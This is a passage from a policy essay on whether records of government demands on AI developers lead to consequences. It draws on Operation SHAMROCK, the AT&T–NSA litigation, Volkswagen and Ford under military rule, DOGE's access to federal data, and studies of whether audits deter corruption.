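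In the model, one company's loss lowers h for every company that later receives the same kind of demand, because a court is less likely to help them. The loss may also raise s for the company that lost, since rivals who have heard about the ruling will comply sooner. A developer with a weak case could help the industry by complying under protest and letting a company with better facts sue first. But if every company waits for a better case, the government never has to defend its demand in court.

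The damage also depends on how a company loses. Lavabit's appeal failed because it had not properly raised its main arguments in the lower court. The appeals court never decided whether the government could demand a company's encryption keys, so the question stayed open for other companies. Lavabit filed a brief supporting Apple in March 2016.

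## What records have achieved years later

Once an agency has the model and the court case is over, approvals and delay have no further effect, but the company's records may still matter if someone with the power to act on them reads them. In past cases, that took anywhere from a few weeks to almost half a century.

| Events | Record and who kept it | How it surfaced | Time to the main result | Result |
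|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies help the US government, from 1945 | A CIA list of past abuses, and Army memoranda in government files | Senate inquiry | 30 years | Companies named and sued, nobody charged |
| AT&T helps the NSA, from 2001 | Technical documents kept by a technician | He gave them to lawyers | 4 years to the first lawsuits, 11 to their end | Congress granted the companies immunity |
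| Volkswagen workers arrested in Brazil, 1972 | Political police files in a state archive | Truth commission, then prosecutors | 48 years | Settlement of 36.3 million reais |
| Ford workers abducted in Argentina, 1976 | Survivors' testimony and papers | Truth commission, then a criminal trial | 42 years | Two managers sentenced to 10 and 12 years |
| A government employee emails Treasury payment data, 2025 | Emails and system logs at the Treasury | Forensic review during a lawsuit | Under 2 months | Breach of policy found, but he already had a new government job |
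| Government employees search Social Security data, 2025 | Search logs and emails at the agency | The agency's own review | 10 months | Government corrected its statements to a court |

The table makes records look more effective than they are, because it can only include cases where a record survived and somebody found it.

### Thirty years of telegrams

From August 1945 to May 1975, the US government got copies of international telegrams from RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International. The Army began the program, known as Operation SHAMROCK, and the NSA later took it over. The dates come from *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, part of the final report of the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976.

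The Church Committee found that the companies had decided at the outset not to keep any documents and that the NSA had none describing its arrangements with them. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider writes that he and a colleague on the committee's staff made no progress for weeks. They learned of the program from about 800 pages of CIA employees' recollections of possible abuses, which mentioned a New York office that the CIA had provided so the NSA could copy telegrams. The NSA agreed to brief Snider only after the committee's chairman had sent written questions and the press had reported a leak. The NSA's retired deputy director explained the rest at his home.

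The committee publicly named the companies on 6 November 1975, over President Ford's objections. Their executives then faced a hostile House hearing. Customers sued, but prosecutors charged nobody. In 1978 Congress passed the law that created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

The companies might have fared better if they had kept records. In March and April 1976, officials found Army memoranda and nine other documents that supported part of the companies' case. ITT had at first refused to help in 1945. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured the companies, at their request, that the government would not prosecute them, but he warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 he tried and failed to get Congress to make the arrangement clearly legal. A company with a one-page note of each meeting could have proved in 1975 that it had raised the legal problem from the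 start. Snider doubted that the companies had found nothing, since the matter had occupied their top managers for at least four years.

Written terms might also have prompted someone to ask questions later. In the early 1960s two of the companies began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search for messages to, from or about particular people. By 1973 its watch list included 600 US citizens. The NSA did not tell the companies how it was using the tapes, and no one could recall a company asking.

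Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, thought the investigation had lasting benefits. Agencies and companies began putting their agreements in writing, and he found the NSA "especially scrupulous" about Americans' communications. He wrote that in about 1999, two years before President Bush authorized the NSA's warrantless program, so any restraint the inquiry produced lasted about 25 years.

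### How Congress ended the AT&T lawsuits

In January 2006 a retired AT&T technician named Mark Klein gave EFF documents about a locked room in San Francisco where, he said, the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. EFF sued AT&T that month. The courts combined about 40 related cases before Judge Vaughn Walker, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*. In July 2006 Walker rejected the argument that the case against AT&T should be dismissed because it would reveal state secrets.

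Two years later, while that ruling was on appeal, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. It required courts to dismiss suits against companies that had helped with the program begun after September 11 if the Attorney General certified that the companies had received a written request. The request had to state that the president had authorized the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful. The NSA's letters to the companies met these requirements. The act did not specify who had to make the legal determination, so even the letter of March 2004, which cited the White House Counsel instead of the Attorney General, could qualify.

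The Attorney General filed his certification in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the claims against the phone companies in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012. The government also won rulings that stopped officials in several states from investigating the companies.

The act that ended the lawsuits also ended customers' chance of compensation, but it ordered a review of the whole program, including the companies' part in it. The Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI examined thousands of documents, among them officials' emails and notes from the time. Five central figures, including former Attorney General John Ashcroft and the vice president's counsel, David Addington, declined to be interviewed or did not reply. The public now has a fairly detailed history of the program, and much of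 it comes from this review and the NSA draft prepared for it.

### Companies that helped dictatorships

Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Prosecutors in both countries later pursued cases about companies that had helped the security forces against their own workers.

Brazil's political police arrested Lúcio Bellentani, a toolmaker and communist organizer, at Volkswagen's plant near São Paulo in 1972. He said they began beating him there, in front of the company's security staff. The police files survived in a state archive, where researchers for Brazil's truth commission found evidence that the company had passed on information about its workers. After unions complained to prosecutors in 2015, Volkswagen hired the historian Christopher Kopper, who reported in 2017 that its plant security had cooperated with the political police. Volkswagen emphasized that he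 had found no clear evidence of a company policy. It settled in September 2020, the year after Bellentani died, for 36.3 million reais, about $6.5 million.

A second Brazilian case depended on the files of Ricardo Rezende, a Catholic priest who spent years collecting testimony about forced labor on a cattle ranch that Volkswagen owned in the Amazon during the 1970s and 1980s. He gave his papers to prosecutors in 2019. In August 2025 a labor court ordered Volkswagen to pay 165 million reais, about $30 million, and the company said it would appeal.

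In the months after Argentina's coup of March 1976, soldiers abducted 24 workers at Ford's factory outside Buenos Aires, some from the plant and others from their homes. Some survivors testified to a truth commission in 1984. In December 2018, a court convicted two former Ford managers, Pedro Müller and Héctor Sibilla, and a former general. It found that the managers had helped the military identify workers and had let soldiers hold some of them on company premises. Other executives had died before the trial.

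Amnesty laws help explain why Ford's managers in Argentina went to trial while Volkswagen's in Brazil did not. Argentina's Congress annulled its amnesty laws in 2003, and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005. Brazil's Supreme Court upheld its 1979 amnesty in 2010, so prosecutors there sought money from the company. Better evidence against individual managers in Brazil would probably not have brought them to trial.

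### DOGE staff and government data

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to give the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group led at first by Elon Musk, "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems. Employees who normally approved access were in much the same position as keyholders at a company under a government order, so logs became more important than approvals.

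The Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments, over $6 trillion a year, mistakenly gave a DOGE employee the power to change data in one of its systems. Logs showed that he changed nothing, according to *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls* (2026) adds that staff corrected the mistake the next day.

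A forensic review found a less serious violation, in which the DOGE employee Marko Elez had emailed two other officials an unencrypted spreadsheet with names and payments without the required approval. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Staffer Broke Treasury Rules Transmitting Personal Data* reported that the Treasury rated the data low risk because it contained no birth dates or Social Security numbers. The department told a court about the email on 14 March 2025, 36 days after Elez resigned. Dissent (2025), under the same title, notes that DOGE had since rehired him at the Social Security Administration. The main lasting result was a list of recommended improvements to the bureau's controls.

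A second DOGE employee at the Treasury had no account of his own, so bureau staff opened systems and showed him whatever he asked to see. GAO reports that the bureau cannot list the systems he viewed, because this "over the shoulder" access creates no log entries linked to him. An AI developer's logs would have the same gap if an engineer typed prompts for an official standing beside her, so they should name whoever requested the prompts as well as the engineer.

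Because of records at Social Security, the government had to correct a statement to a judge. On 20 March 2025 the judge restricted DOGE's access to personal data, and four days later the agency told her it had revoked that access. In January 2026 government lawyers filed a correction, which Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions suing the agency, forwarded to the appeals court. A DOGE team member had been searching personal data until about 9:30 on the morning of the agency's statement. The agency had also granted new access twice after the judge's order. Its records showed that nobody had used the first grant, but it could not tell whether anyone had viewed personal data under the second.

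The review also found that a team member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The agency found no evidence that the group had received Social Security data. It sent two referrals to the office that enforces limits on federal employees' political activity. Team members had shared data for ten days through Cloudflare, an outside server that the agency had not approved. The agency cannot determine what they put there.

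Within 11 days, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) jointly wrote to the agency for an explanation. The courts were slower. In April 2026 a full appeals court called the admissions "alarming" but voted nine to six to lift the injunction against DOGE because the unions had not shown irreparable harm. In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland then allowed the unions to demand documents and question officials. The government argued in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants Motion to Rescind or Stay the Courts April 14 Order* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. The judge refused to withdraw her order, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

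In a related case, a New York judge ruled on 20 October 2026 that the federal personnel office had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access to millions of employees' records. Trujillo (2026) notes in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that many DOGE staff had already left the government and the office had withdrawn their access. The court has not yet decided on a remedy.

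### An unproven claim about disabled monitoring

In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an IT worker at the National Labor Relations Board, alleged that DOGE staff had entered the board's systems in March and had disabled security monitoring tools. RedState's *Months of DOGE Panic, Zero Evidence* (2026) summarizes his claims and argues that congressional auditors have undercut them. The audit, GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), found no log-ins by DOGE staff, but it covered only 16 April to 25 July 2025 and did not examine March.

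GAO reports only that the deletion of DOGE accounts in August 2025 prevented it from verifying how much access they had given users. The sign-in logs survived. Critics have overstated what was lost. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) quotes a WIRED article that says the deletion eliminated the records of what users had accessed. The board's inspector general began investigating Berulis's claims in May 2025 and had not finished by July 2026.

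This dispute would be easier to settle if someone outside the board had held daily fingerprints of its logs.

### Whether expected scrutiny changes behavior

Officials may also behave better if they expect someone to read the record later. The best evidence for this comes from local government.

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied a Brazilian program that chooses municipalities for federal audits by public lottery. Some municipalities were drawn more than once, so the researchers could compare those audited before with those being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against local officials 20% more likely. The researchers attribute most of the reduction in corruption to officials' fear of legal penalties, and less to fear of losing an election.

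Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tests expectations more directly. In about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, he told a randomly chosen group in advance that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was 4%. Engineers later estimated what each road should have cost, and the missing share of spending was about eight percentage points lower in villages that expected an audit. But those villages also gave more of the jobs to officials' relatives, so some officials seem to have switched to favoritism that auditors were less likely to catch.

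Recording alone showed no such benefit in a trial in Washington, D.C. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers and reported in 2019 that the cameras had no statistically detectable effect on use of force or complaints. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which may have hidden some effect. Another plausible explanation is that supervisors rarely watch footage unless someone complains, whereas the Brazilian and Indonesian officials knew auditors would examine their accounts.

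These results apply only weakly to a national leader. A Brazilian mayor cannot dismiss the federal auditor or choose the judge, while a president may appoint the inspectors, direct the prosecutors and pardon the people involved. Senior officials who expect scrutiny may also prepare better legal cover. Gonzales valued the Attorney General's approval of the NSA program partly because it would help in any later inquiry, and the program continued.

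Records probably deter subordinates more than they deter the leader. The deputy who signs a demand for a model, the agency lawyer who drafts it and the engineer who carries it out are less sure than the leader of being protected, and their careers may continue long after the leader has gone. A company can strengthen the deterrent by telling each of them, before they act, that the log will name them and that an outside auditor will read it on a fixed date.

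### What breaks the chain from record to consequence

A leader may be immune from prosecution whatever the record contains. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. It also limited prosecutors' use of official acts as evidence. A president who ordered an agency to obtain an unrestricted model would probably claim this immunity, though his subordinates could not.

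Subordinates may get a pardon. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, took thousands of pages of notes, including some on secret arms sales to Iran in 1985 and 1986. Investigators found them years later, and in 1992 prosecutors charged him with lying about the notes and about what he knew. President George H. W. Bush pardoned him that December, less than two weeks before his trial was due to start.

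Secrecy can keep a good record out of court. AT&T customers also sued the government in 2008. In 2019 a judge ended that case, partly because deciding it would have required state secrets as evidence, and the appeals court agreed.

Officials also destroy records, or avoid making them. AP's *Watchdog says Secret Service deleted Jan. 6 text messages* reports that the agency's texts from 5 and 6 January 2021 disappeared in what it called a device-replacement program, after an inspector general had asked for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New disclosures reveal how DOGE actually worked* (2026) reports that DOGE members often used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Some of their work was still recorded in ordinary email. DOGE members testified that they had only advised a federal agency on which humanities grants to cancel, but the agency's acting chair had written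 to one of them that "it's your decision."

Someone has to be available to read the records that survive. The Treasury's inspector general lost nearly a third of its staff in DOGE-led cuts, according to a report by House Democrats described in Bloomberg Government's *DOGE ‘Starved’ Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026). If a regime never loses power, nobody with authority may ever want to read them. The Volkswagen and Ford cases both took a change of government and then decades more.

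Invented numbers can illustrate how the chance of a penalty falls at each step. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone records a demand accurately, an 80% chance that the record survives, and a 50% chance that an outsider reads and publishes it. The public then learns of the demand in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Suppose also that the law still allows a penalty in 30% of those cases, and that the authorities impose a penalty in half of the cases where the law allows it. The chance that a demand leads to a penalty is about 5%.

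A perfect log would raise the first two figures to 100% and the chance of a penalty to 7.5%. Ensuring that an outsider reads the existing log would raise the chance of a penalty further, to about 11%. A company that already has a sound log should therefore next work on finding an outside reader, such as an auditor with a fixed date for opening the log or a congressional committee that knows it exists. Even then, records are much more likely to inform the public than to lead to punishment.

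### Why a company may not want the record

A record of government compulsion protects a company. The 2008 immunity covered phone companies that had received letters from the government, while the telegraph companies had no comparable records of their own to produce in 1975. A detailed log can also clear people, as the Treasury's did when it showed that nobody had used the access granted by mistake.

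If an executive emails an agency to offer more than it asked for, that email may become the main exhibit in a lawsuit against the company. Company lawyers therefore have reason to keep the government's letter, discourage minutes of the meeting that preceded it, and tell as few people as possible. Each telegraph company let only two or three people know about SHAMROCK because it worried that the program might be illegal.

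Time weakens the incentive to keep good records. Executives who cooperate get the contract or the goodwill immediately, and any payment falls to their successors decades later. Volkswagen's 2020 settlement equaled about 13 minutes of the group's revenue that year, and the prospect of it would hardly have influenced a manager in 1972. The Ford sentences are more frightening because they fell on individuals, but both men had already spent most of their lives free.

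Fixed retention rules and outside copies reduce the temptation to destroy records, because executives must commit to keeping them before knowing which ones will make them look bad. Congress could go further by protecting a company from lawsuits only if it kept the government's request, the approvals and an account of what it supplied. The 2008 act required only proof of the request, so a company could qualify for protection without showing what it had handed over.

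If companies can expect immunity in return for good paperwork, they may help with an unlawful program they would otherwise have refused. Congress could limit immunity to demands made under a named statute, which would exclude letters that cite only the president's constitutional powers. It could also let customers sue the government when they cannot sue the company, and allow a judge to examine secret evidence in private so the case can go ahead.
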